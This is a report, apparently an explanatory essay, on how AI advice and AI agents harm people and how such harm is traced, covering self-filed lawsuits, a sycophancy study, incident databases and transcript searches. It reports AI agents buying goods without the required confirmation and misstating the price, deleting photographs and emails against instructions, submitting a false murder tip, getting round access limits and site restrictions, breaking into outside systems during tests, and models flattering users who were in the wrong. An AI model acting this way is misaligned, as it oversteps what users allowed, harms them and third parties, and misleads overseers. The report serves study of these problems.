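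These shares are too small to account for all the extra cases. If the sample is typical, the 10.5% share amounts to about 4,300 of 41,377 cases, roughly a quarter of the unexpected 17,000. But the detector would miss people who asked a chatbot whether to sue and then wrote the complaint themselves, or who rewrote its draft. Other causes may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy cannot prove that AI is driving the increase. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, a critic named Tashea points to rising consumer debt and notes that filings by self-represented people also grew by nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013, around the Great Recession.

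The recession is a weak precedent, though, because the self-represented share of cases stayed within its usual narrow range throughout those years. AI probably caused part of the increase, given the timing and the types of case, but nobody has measured how much.

### Who gains and who pays

Without a chatbot, someone who can't afford a lawyer may not sue at all. A worker with a genuine claim for unpaid wages can now use one to write a readable complaint in an evening. The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling* reports that a judge named Braswell often finds arguments easier to follow when AI has helped to draft them, despite some errors. This improves access to justice because people can get a hearing they might not otherwise have had, even though MLex reports that it has not brought more success in court.

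Some of the harm falls on people who never used the chatbot. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites a law firm's finding that employment lawsuits by people without lawyers rose 49% in a year. Employers have to answer even the weak claims, judges have to read them all, and other people's cases may wait longer. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*, federal judges have called the trend an "existential threat" to the judiciary while acknowledging that AI could widen access to justice.

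The US arm of the Japanese insurer Nippon Life has tried to recover such costs by suing OpenAI over a user's AI-assisted litigation. Unlike the plaintiffs in the health lawsuits, who took the advice themselves or lost a family member who did, Nippon Life had not asked the chatbot for anything. Whether OpenAI is liable for what a user chose to file depends on legal rules about causation.

Some filings also cite court decisions that do not exist. The invented case name, court and date can look normal. The user may lose credibility or face a penalty, and the opponent has to spend time searching for the decision. Counts of invented citations include only the ones that somebody caught.

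Courts are unusually good at catching fabricated citations. A filing is a dated public document, an opponent has a strong reason to check it, and a judge often has to respond in writing. Anyone with a legal database can find out that a cited case doesn't exist. Court statistics also go back far enough to show what was normal before ChatGPT, which is why Shah and Levy could detect a change.

Courts see only the people who file. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that they have no case, or gives a deadline that is a month too late, the tenant may never sue and no court will learn of the mistake. Court records could therefore give the impression that AI mainly produces weak lawsuits, because they omit the sound claims it discouraged.

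### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Most disputes never reach a court, and the other person may not know that a chatbot was involved. The main evidence on how AI advice affects these disputes is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. The study first tested how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

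| Material | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by the models |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 descriptions of harmful acts, such as forging a signature | no comparison | 47% |

The headline result is that models endorsed users 49% more often than people did. The 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points, averaged over the advice requests and the Reddit posts, and the 87% in the table is based on that reading. The human figure for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

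The endorsement was often subtle. In an example from Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that the deception seemed "to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. These models are no longer new, but the more recent ChatGPT-5.5 was also very agreeable in Maier and colleagues' donation experiment.

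The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot, sending eight messages each. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

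| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying how warm the reply sounded | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +25% | −10% |

The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment, where willingness fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

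All of these are measures of intention. The researchers did not check whether anyone later apologised, made peace or ended a friendship. People sometimes apologise after saying they won't, and often put off apologies they have promised. Some users do act on such advice, including the Claude users who regretted sending AI-drafted messages, but the experiments can't show how many relationships suffer.

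The experiments also compared endorsement only with criticism. They had no neutral condition because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap may therefore come from critical replies making people more willing to apologise than they would have been without advice. In the experiment with real conflicts, nobody heard the other side, so some participants may have been right not to apologise, for example to someone who had treated them badly.

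Still, the other person's absence from the conversation is part of the problem. Sycophantic replies mentioned that person's point of view less often, and participants rated the flattering chatbot as no less objective than the critical one. They trusted a reply less when they knew it came from an AI than when they believed a person had written it, but it shifted their judgement just as much.

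## What changes when the assistant carries out the action itself?

In the cases so far, a person read an answer and then paid, swallowed something, filed a lawsuit or refused to apologise. An assistant that takes actions can do that second step itself. The user still makes a request, but may never see any advice to accept or reject.

### How an acting assistant works

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to buy or delete anything. The developer gives the model a set of tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that manages files. The model reads the user's request, picks a tool and writes a command for it. The surrounding software sends the command to that tool and returns the result to the model as text or a screenshot. The model then writes the next command, and this continues until the task is finished or the model stops and writes a question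 to the user.

If the model misreads a result, its next command may be wrong too. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, tested an early OpenAI assistant called Operator, which worked through its own web browser. He describes the test in *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), which the AI Incident Database reproduces. He was paying $68 a month for internet and asked Operator to look for a cheaper plan. It reported one for $13 a month, but the provider's page showed "-$13", meaning $13 less than he was paying, or about $55. Fowler noticed because he looked at the page himself. When he asked for the full price, Operator gave the right total and found in the small print that it would rise by $16 after an introductory period.

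### Five degrees of delegation

Assistants differ in how much they do without the user. Suppose a woman needs printer ink, and the assistant picks a cartridge that doesn't fit. The table shows that purchase at five degrees of delegation. In every row, her bank could refuse the payment but would have no reason to.

| Degree | What the assistant does | Who could last have stopped the order | What record remains |
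|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests | Names a cartridge and a shop | The woman, while finding the cartridge and paying for it | The transcript, and a separate receipt that doesn't mention the assistant |
| Drafts | Writes an order for her to email to the shop | The woman, before sending the email | The draft in the transcript and the sent email, which someone can compare |
| Fills in | Puts the cartridge in the basket and enters her details | The woman, at the shop's checkout page | The transcript, a log of what the assistant entered, and the receipt |
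| Acts after approval | Describes the order, asks for a yes, then places it | The woman, when the assistant asks | All of the above, plus the question and her answer |
| Acts alone | Orders ink whenever the printer runs low | Nobody she knows of, though she may be able to cancel afterwards | Her original instruction, the log of commands and the receipt |

An important difference between the third and fourth rows is what she sees before buying. At the checkout page, she sees the shop's own picture, price and compatibility list. When the assistant asks for approval, she may see only its description of that page, which can be wrong, as Fowler's internet plan shows.

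The degree can also change without the user knowing. In each of the three consumer cases below, the assistant did something its user had not agreed to.

### The eggs Fowler didn't order

Fowler also asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged it in to his grocery accounts so it could search them, but he didn't think about the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order. He told it it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead, it moved on to the delivery service Instacart, and he walked away from his computer.

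A few minutes later his phone alerted him to a card payment. Operator had spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs, with $13.19 going to the eggs and $18.24 to delivery, service, priority handling, a bag and a tip. The AI Incident Database dates the purchase to 7 February 2025.

Fowler had asked Operator for a suggestion, but it acted without his confirmation. OpenAI's rules required Operator to get the user's confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that the company was making the confirmation requirements stricter.

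Operator listed the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout page obscured some of the fees. So even if it had asked first, Fowler might have approved a price that was $11.75 too low.

Few well-documented cases from 2026 involve an AI assistant buying something the user didn't want, though personal-finance publishers now treat such purchases as a practical problem. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, from November 2026, explains how readers can protect themselves against "rogue AI buys". The better-documented consumer cases from 2026 involve deleted data.

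### Deleted photographs and emails

In February 2026 Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Anthropic's assistant Claude Cowork to tidy his wife's desktop. According to the technology site dev.ua, the assistant asked for permission to delete some temporary Microsoft Office files, and he agreed. It then deleted a folder containing about 15 years of her photographs.

In *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC*, Landymore cites a screenshot Davidov shared, in which Claude explained that a script had treated the folder of photographs as a separate, empty folder and deleted it. The photographs weren't in the computer's trash, because the command erases files directly. Davidov recovered them only after Apple's support staff told him how to restore an earlier backup. They belonged to his wife, who had given neither the instruction nor the approval.

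Later that month Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta who works on making AI systems do what people intend, connected an assistant called OpenClaw to her main email inbox. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. It had worked well for weeks on a smaller, less important test inbox, but on her main inbox it started deleting emails. The commands she sent from her phone didn't stop it, and she had to rush to the computer it was running on. TechBriefly puts the loss at more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the assistant tried to delete them.

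Yue said the assistant had lost her instruction during compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a task runs long, the software replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. If the summary leaves out "do nothing until I say so", the model carries on as if the user had never written it. A large inbox contains far more text than a small one, which may be why the problem did not appear during weeks of testing.

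Both accounts come from the users. We can't tell from such incidents how common the problem is, because people rarely post when an assistant tidies a desktop correctly.

A message can be harder to undo than a deletion, because deleted data can be restored from a backup but the recipient may already have read the message. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.6 had, in rare instances, sent unauthorised emails to complete its tasks. The Claude users who regretted sending AI-drafted messages, by contrast, had sent them themselves.

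### A false tip about a murder

The AI action furthest from what anyone wanted happened during a test. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders.

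This case is relevant because the outside body that received the tip didn't know an AI system had sent it. The tip appeared to come from a member of the public. Someone who acts on a chatbot's answer can explain themselves when a clerk, doctor or police officer asks questions, but there was no such person here. This isn't a case of harm from AI advice, because no user had asked for anything.

It did little damage, because the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. If it had passed the filter, detectives might have spent time on it, and a victim's family might have heard of a new lead that didn't exist.

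Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, though Landymore gives 8 October. The police found the tip in the website's records only after Anthropic told them about it, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

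Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts the behaviour it found into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits on the model's own web tool

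Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Fortune reports that in one case, a model was supposed to stop before submitting forms to a government website but submitted them anyway. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. A consumer's assistant with the same tendency could respond to a failed booking by making a different one that the user didn't want.

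Anthropic's own assessment is that the cases it has found so far had "minimal real-world impact". It is changing its training in response, and Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### Less time to reconsider, but a better record

When people act on advice themselves, they usually have time to change their minds. The man who replaced his salt with bromide had months in which a doubt, a relative or a warning on the packet could have stopped him. Operator completed a purchase less than ten minutes after Fowler's request, while he was away from the screen. An assistant can also repeat a mistake faster than its owner can react, as Yue found.

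An action the assistant carries out itself leaves more evidence than its advice does. The doctors who treated the bromide patient never learned what ChatGPT had told him. Fowler could reconstruct much of what Operator had done, down to the 25-cent bag fee, because he had its messages, the card alert and the details of the order. An assistant's log can contain the request, each command and each result, in order and with times.

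The other service's receipt is better evidence of what happened than the assistant's own account. Fowler's card alert was correct, while Operator's total was wrong. An assistant's log can also have deliberate gaps. Operator stopped recording while a user typed in a password, which protected the user's privacy.

A log also helps only once someone reads it, which can take months even at the company that holds the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models that broke into real outside systems during security tests while they believed they were in a simulation with no internet access. An early search of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. That incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

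Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. No one could check nearly as thoroughly for harm from advice that people followed at home. But Anthropic knew what kind of event it was looking for, and breaking into a server leaves technical traces. A mistake such as ordering the wrong ink cartridge would be harder to find, because the order looks much like a correct one.

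### Do approval prompts work?

The obvious way to give people their time back is to make the assistant ask before it acts. For such a prompt to prevent harm, three things have to go right:

chance of stopping a harmful act = chance that the assistant asks × chance that the prompt reveals the problem × chance that the user reads it and refuses

Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant asks for approval before 95% of harmful actions, the request reveals the problem in 80% of those cases, and the user then reads it and refuses half the time. Asking would stop 38% of harmful actions (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.38). If the user approves nearly everything by habit and catches one in ten of the problems revealed, the figure falls to about 8%.

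The three consumer cases failed at the first two steps. Operator never asked Fowler for approval. OpenClaw stopped waiting for Yue's approval after it lost the instruction to do so. Claude Cowork asked Davidov about temporary Office files, but the prompt didn't indicate that his photographs were at risk. A careful reader would probably have approved it too, so his case is poor evidence that people approve requests without thinking.

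The evidence about habit is therefore indirect. Most people in the British trial of personal advice said they had followed the chatbot despite a general warning to be cautious, but a warning before a conversation differs from a request to approve a particular payment. Researchers could measure habitual approval directly by planting an occasional wrong order among many correct ones and counting how many users refuse it.

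There is also pressure to make assistants ask users less often. Fowler called the constant pauses for information one of Operator's biggest limitations, and an assistant that needs watching saves little time. Some software lets users turn off approval requests. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user blames the company's Antigravity assistant for wiping a hard drive with decades of personal files. The user says the default configuration let the software run commands automatically, so nobody saw the destructive command before it ran. Nobody appears to have verified this account.

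How well an approval rule works depends largely on what enforces it. Yue's instruction was a sentence in a conversation, and it worked only as long as the model had it and followed it. If the email program holds every deletion until the owner clicks a button, the owner's approval is required even if the model loses or doesn't follow the instruction. The program can also show the owner the actual list of emails, which addresses the second step too. If it asks for approval only for payments, deletions and outgoing messages, people will see fewer prompts and may be more likely to read them.

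### How a shop or bank can tell who placed the order

Operator bought the eggs through Fowler's Instacart account, with his saved card, for delivery to his address. The order probably looked to Instacart like his other orders.

In 2025, payment networks began introducing ways to tell whether an assistant or the customer is making a purchase. Mastercard's Agent Pay uses stand-in card numbers tied to a registered assistant, so the bank can recognise its payments. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an assistant adds a digital signature to its requests, and the shop checks that the signature belongs to an approved assistant. Both depend on the assistant taking part, so an assistant that uses a browser under the customer's login can still pass for the customer.

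The fact that an assistant placed an order doesn't show whether the customer wanted it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol addresses this by recording the information each participant in a transaction received. If the woman with the printer complained, these records could help establish whether the shop had listed the wrong model or the assistant had misread the listing, but even a perfect record wouldn't settle who has to pay. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) also argues that the protocol is no help when an assistant buys something its user didn't approve.

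The usual grounds for disputing a card payment don't fit these purchases well. A customer normally tells the bank that a thief used the card, that the goods never came or that they weren't as described. None of these applied to Fowler's eggs. The shop could have shown a valid login, a valid card and a completed delivery, while the best evidence that he hadn't agreed to the purchase was in his conversation with Operator.

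*Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls legal protections for purchases by AI "murky". *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that a coalition of global banks fears AI shopping agents are outpacing consumer protections and could expose card details. An assistant that shops alone could also pay a fake shop before anyone has looked at the website.

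Approval prompts also create a record of consent, even when the customer clicks "yes" without reading. The shop or the AI company can use that record against a later complaint, even if the prompt didn't protect the customer.

Payment records can't help when the action involves no payment. An assistant that submits a form to a clinic, a landlord or a police tip line leaves no card number or receipt, and the staff who receive the form may have only a name and a message to judge it by.

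## How can a harm be traced back to a conversation?

Advice that someone follows outside the conversation usually leaves two records that nobody puts together. The AI company has the transcript, while a hospital, bank, court or family has the evidence of the harm. Investigators can start from a harm and look for the conversation, start from conversations and look for a harm, or get permission to match the two sets of records.

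| Method | Who holds the records | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Medical case report | The clinic, and the patient if the transcript survives | Patients who don't mention a chatbot |
| Search of health records | The health service | People whose notes name no chatbot, or who never saw a doctor |
| Family's search or lawsuit | The family and the AI company, then the court | Deleted conversations, and losses too small to sue over |
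| Complaint | The regulator, lawyer or website that receives it | People who don't know that the advice was wrong |
| Incident database | Its editors, working mostly from news reports | Harms that no journalist wrote about |
| Classification of transcripts | The AI company | Whatever happened after the last message |
| Linked records | Researchers, with consent | People who refuse, or who have died |

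### Two patients, one with a transcript

The doctors who treated the bromide patient never saw his transcript. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) were able to read the chat logs of a 26-year-old woman they treated for psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with reality. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes what they found.

A woman who worked in medicine had gone 36 hours without proper sleep while on call. She began using GPT-4o for everyday questions, then asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. She gave it details about him and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and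 said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could talk to her brother.

A patient might remember the encouragement from such a night and forget the warnings, or the reverse, but the logs contain both, in order. Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that the chatbot helped the delusions form and was not just their subject, as a television or radio can be.

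It isn't clear from the logs how much her lack of sleep, or the stimulant she took for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, contributed to her delusions. Three months later she relapsed after another period of little sleep, and this time ChatGPT had done little to encourage the delusions. Akanksha Dadlani, a psychiatrist who was not involved in the case, told Live Science that a case report like this can establish only a correlation.

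Most case reports have no transcript, and many cases go unreported because the patient doesn't mention a chatbot. Some patients say they used one but not what they discussed with it, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* recommends that clinicians ask which models a patient uses, why, how often and with what effect on work and relationships. The clinicians in that case regarded the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the main cause.

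### Thirty-eight patients in ten million notes

A doctor may mention a chatbot in a patient's notes even if nobody publishes the case. A group led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, searched for such mentions in the records of one region's psychiatric services. The records covered 53,974 patients and 10.7 million notes from September 2022 to June 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten ChatGPT-generated misspellings of each.

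Only 181 notes, from 126 patients, contained any of these words. Two researchers read them separately, discussed their disagreements and agreed that the notes of 38 patients were compatible with a harmful effect. Eleven of these cases mainly involved delusions, six suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients using chatbots in ways that might help them, such as making sense of their symptoms or easing loneliness.

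Thirty-eight patients are 0.07% of the total, but this is not a rate of harm, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only "Gemini" or "AI". Chatbots appeared in the notes of 0.23% of all patients. In KFF's later American survey, 16% of all adults had asked a chatbot about mental health within a year. The countries and dates differ, but a gap this wide suggests that most chatbot use went unrecorded.

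Mentions of chatbots became more common over the period. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff and calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that the search missed many people. It is less clear how many of the 38 would have become just as ill without a chatbot, and the researchers stress that they did not establish that chatbots were the cause.

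This method suits psychiatry, where a delusion about ChatGPT is itself a symptom and so goes into the notes. It would work less well for someone like Scott Winters, because a doctor treating a blood clot has little reason to record where the patient got the idea of resting at home. Outside researchers can't easily check the Danish result, because Danish law forbids the group to share the data.

### Families, lawyers and complaints

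Relatives have supplied some of the fullest transcripts in fatal cases, including those of Sam Nelson and Thongbue Wongbandue. Both families needed access to a device or account where the messages were still saved. A lawsuit can produce more records, because a court can order a company to preserve and hand over those the family can't open. But each side quotes the passages that help it, and few people would sue over a loss as small as £200.

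Complaints can reveal smaller harms if the person harmed suspects the advice and knows where to complain. Fraud victims, for example, tend to report the fraudster rather than the chatbot. A complaint to a lawyer usually stays confidential unless it becomes a lawsuit. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter, whose blog post is the source here (Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*), adds that most people have never heard of the public collections that accept reports of chatbot harm.

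Many people complain on social media instead. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, collected Reddit discussions of seven chatbots from November 2022 to June 2025 and kept 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. They had an AI model sort the problems into seven categories from a US government framework, and the model chose the right category for 87% of a test sample. The most common complaint was that the chatbots were unreliable. That category includes wrong answers that merely amused people as well as ones that lost people money, so the number of complaints doesn't show how many people were harmed.

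### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. The other large collection is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that, as of about April 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By mid-July the OECD total had reached about 16,358. The collections differ because editors compile the AI Incident Database, while the OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news articles.

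Both depend on someone publishing the story first. Nelson died on 31 May 2025, SFGATE reported it on 5 January 2026, and the AI Incident Database created its entry on 14 February, 259 days after his death. If his mother hadn't read his logs and spoken to a reporter, there might be no entry. Software then classified the case as "exposure to toxic content", so a researcher searching under misinformation could miss it.

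The number of entries also differs from the number of events, for several reasons:

- The OECD's software processes news in four-day windows, so a story that returns to the headlines months later can become a second incident.
- It can also merge separate events. The OECD's *ChatGPT Implicated in Multiple Fatal Incidents* combines Nelson's overdose with a double poisoning in South Korea and a shooting in Florida.
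- A study can become an incident. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) is an entry about the Danish research. Its AI-written explanation states that chatbot use "has directly led to" worsening illness, which the researchers had said they could not show.
- The AI Incident Database files a case with the same causes, harms and AI system as an earlier one under the earlier entry. A second overdose like Nelson's might therefore not add to the total.

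The totals also depend on where editors look. Atherton (2026), one of the database's editors, reports that the database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, a faster rate than in 2025, when the total was 346 (TechRound, 2026). But the new batch included older cases and a concentrated collection from Kosovo, so the faster rate is poor evidence that harm is growing. In an earlier roundup, the AI Incident Database (2026) describes searching Balkan news for incidents its editors had missed, and acknowledges that its entries are always only a fraction of the incidents that occur.

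Harm from advice seems especially likely to be missing from incident collections. Of the 346 incidents in 2025, 179 involved deepfakes, fabricated images, video or audio of real people. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that news-based collections favour sudden, alarming events with legal consequences. Growing dependence on a chatbot or a slow change in someone's beliefs rarely has a clear date or makes the news. Every account in that study came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or company, rather than directly from a child.

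TIME reports on an effort to interpret data from incident databases with methods from disease surveillance, which also has to work from incomplete reports. Even with better methods, researchers would lack details of what happened. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the databases mostly hold high-level information, which is enough to identify trends, while developers can collect much more detailed data about their own systems.

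### Five million people, or fewer than 1,618 incidents

Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), based on a July 2026 survey, puts the number of UK adults harmed at about 5.4 million. By the end of that month, the AI Incident Database's numbering had reached 1618, covering AI incidents of every kind worldwide. Even if every entry were about AI advice in the UK, there would be more than 3,300 harmed people per entry.

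The true number of British entries about advice must be far smaller, because the AI Incident Database also includes harms that involve AI but not AI advice. For example, one entry in its *General public of the United Kingdom*, a page that lists incidents by who was harmed, concerns scammers who targeted a man in Southampton with deepfakes of celebrities.

The survey and the database cover different harms. The survey can include a man who embarrassed himself by following bad dating advice, even though his story would be very unlikely to make the news. It can't include someone who died after following medical advice, though the database could.

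In the survey, 13% of the advice-seekers, equivalent to about three million adults, were unsure whether wrong advice had caused them a problem. Often nobody else could tell them, since 18% of all UK adults said they had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without first checking it with anyone.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that a database's count is a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, even with some double counting, because underreporting is so widespread. This is plausible for harm from advice, although some entries may be near misses or false allegations. The true figure is almost certainly far higher than the database's. Whether it is above or below 5.4 million depends largely on how serious a problem must be to count as harm.

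### Searching 1.5 million conversations

An AI company doesn't have to wait for a complaint, because it can search its own transcripts. In the largest published search for signs that users might come to harm in this way, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, Claude models did the reading. A small model removed conversations with nothing relevant in them, such as purely technical work, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks:

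- reality distortion, in which the user may come to believe something false, for example because the AI confirms a delusion
- value judgement distortion, in which the user relies on the AI for moral judgements, such as whether a partner is a bad person
- action distortion, in which the user leaves personal decisions or actions to the AI, for example by having it write a break-up message

The researchers call this the potential for "disempowerment", meaning that a person's beliefs become less accurate, or that their judgements or actions no longer fit their own values. They also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened. The last column applies each rate to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a volume the researchers use as an illustration.

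| Finding | Share of conversations | Conversations per day |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that reality distortion had happened | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that action distortion had happened | 0.018% | 18,000 |

The study mostly measures the potential for harm because researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone valued before the conversation or did after it. Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor. The doctor controls access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about the illness, which creates a potential for harm, but whether the patient is harmed depends on how the doctor uses that control.

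A distortion counted as having actually happened only if there was evidence of it in the same conversation, such as a user expressing regret or describing acting on a false belief. Some users had filed documents, ended relationships or moved home because of beliefs the AI had endorsed. Most of them still held those beliefs, so a search for regret alone would have missed them. The researchers found no confirmed cases of value judgement distortion, but a person whose values have shifted may not notice for years.

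About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were rated as having moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three risks, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software development. Software accounted for roughly 40% of all conversations, so the overall average is much lower than the rates for personal advice.

The ratings are approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but there were only four levels, so rating a moderate case as severe would still count as agreement. Fewer than one in a thousand cases were severe, so even a low rate of such errors could distort the count of severe cases. The first filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe.

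The search also wasn't designed to find injuries. If the bromide patient got a correct answer about cleaning, a conversation like his could have received the rating "none", which covers accurate information. The figures come from one company's users in one week. Sharma and colleagues have published their instructions to the models so that other companies can run the same search, but outsiders can't run it without the transcripts.

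The researchers also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic keeps these for longer. Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the models had changed, different people were giving ratings, or users had become more willing to confide in Claude.

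### Why the transcript stops too soon

In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, Tannenbaum (2026) examined how often a transcript includes the outcome of shopping advice. Tannenbaum works for Aiso, a company that helps brands become more visible in AI answers, and used 317 conversations from the company's database. Only 68 involved someone who really wanted help with a purchase, and one of those was a partial copy of another. The remaining 67 dated from April 2023 to July 2025, and 38 of them were about places to stay.

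In 52 of the 67 conversations, the assistant suggested options or places to buy. The user wrote again in 23 of those 52, but in five only about something else. The other 18 conversations contained 47 follow-up messages, in which users asked for more options, compared prices or checked cancellation terms. One user rejected the suggested accommodation as too expensive and too far away. No user reported buying anything, committed to a purchase or gave up on the idea.

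This doesn't mean that the advice had no effect. Tannenbaum cites a July 2026 survey in which 57.5% of Americans who used AI at least occasionally said they had bought something because a chatbot recommended it. Like the Uswitch question, this one asked about "ever", and a small chance adds up over many conversations. If each request for shopping advice has a probability q of leading to a purchase, then after m requests:

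share who have ever bought something = 1 − (1 − q)^m

Suppose, for illustration, that a typical user has made 50 such requests. A 57.5% share then requires q to be only about 1.7%. At that rate, 18 conversations would show no purchase nearly three times out of four, even if every buyer came back to report it.

The sample is small, commercially selected and labelled by a single AI assistant without independent human checks, so its percentages don't describe chatbot use in general. But the reasons for the missing outcomes apply widely. People usually stop writing when they have the answer they wanted, then act on it outside the chat by buying the product, taking the tablet or sending the letter. If they write again, they may start a new conversation or use a different chatbot. Harm can also take months to appear, as it did in the bromide case.

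A transcript is more likely to include the outcome when someone keeps chatting while acting on the advice, as Nelson did when he asked about his blurred vision. If someone asks once about dizziness and then goes to bed, the transcript doesn't show what happened next.

### Matching the two sets of records

Researchers could connect conversations to prescriptions in the Sichuan hospital experiment because the hospital offered the chatbot and kept the medical records. When patients use ChatGPT at home, no single organisation has both the conversations and the records, so researchers need patients' permission to combine them.

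Psychiatrists at UCSF planned to begin a study of this kind with Stanford University in 2026 (UCSF, 2026). They intend to compare the chat logs of people with mental illness against their medical histories and treatment records. Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists in the case of the woman who had lost her brother, hopes to find patterns in the logs that predict a crisis. He suggests that companies could then restrict a user's access to the chatbot or, if the user is a child, alert the parents.

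Linking chat logs to medical records carries a high privacy risk, because the logs contain much more than medical questions. In the Uswitch survey, 17% of UK adults had told a chatbot something personal that they had never told anyone else. A linked record would put that secret beside a diagnosis and a date of admission, and removing the name may not hide the person's identity. Even without transcripts, the Danish researchers could not publish the exact number of patients in any group smaller than five. Logs also describe partners, children and colleagues who have not consented.

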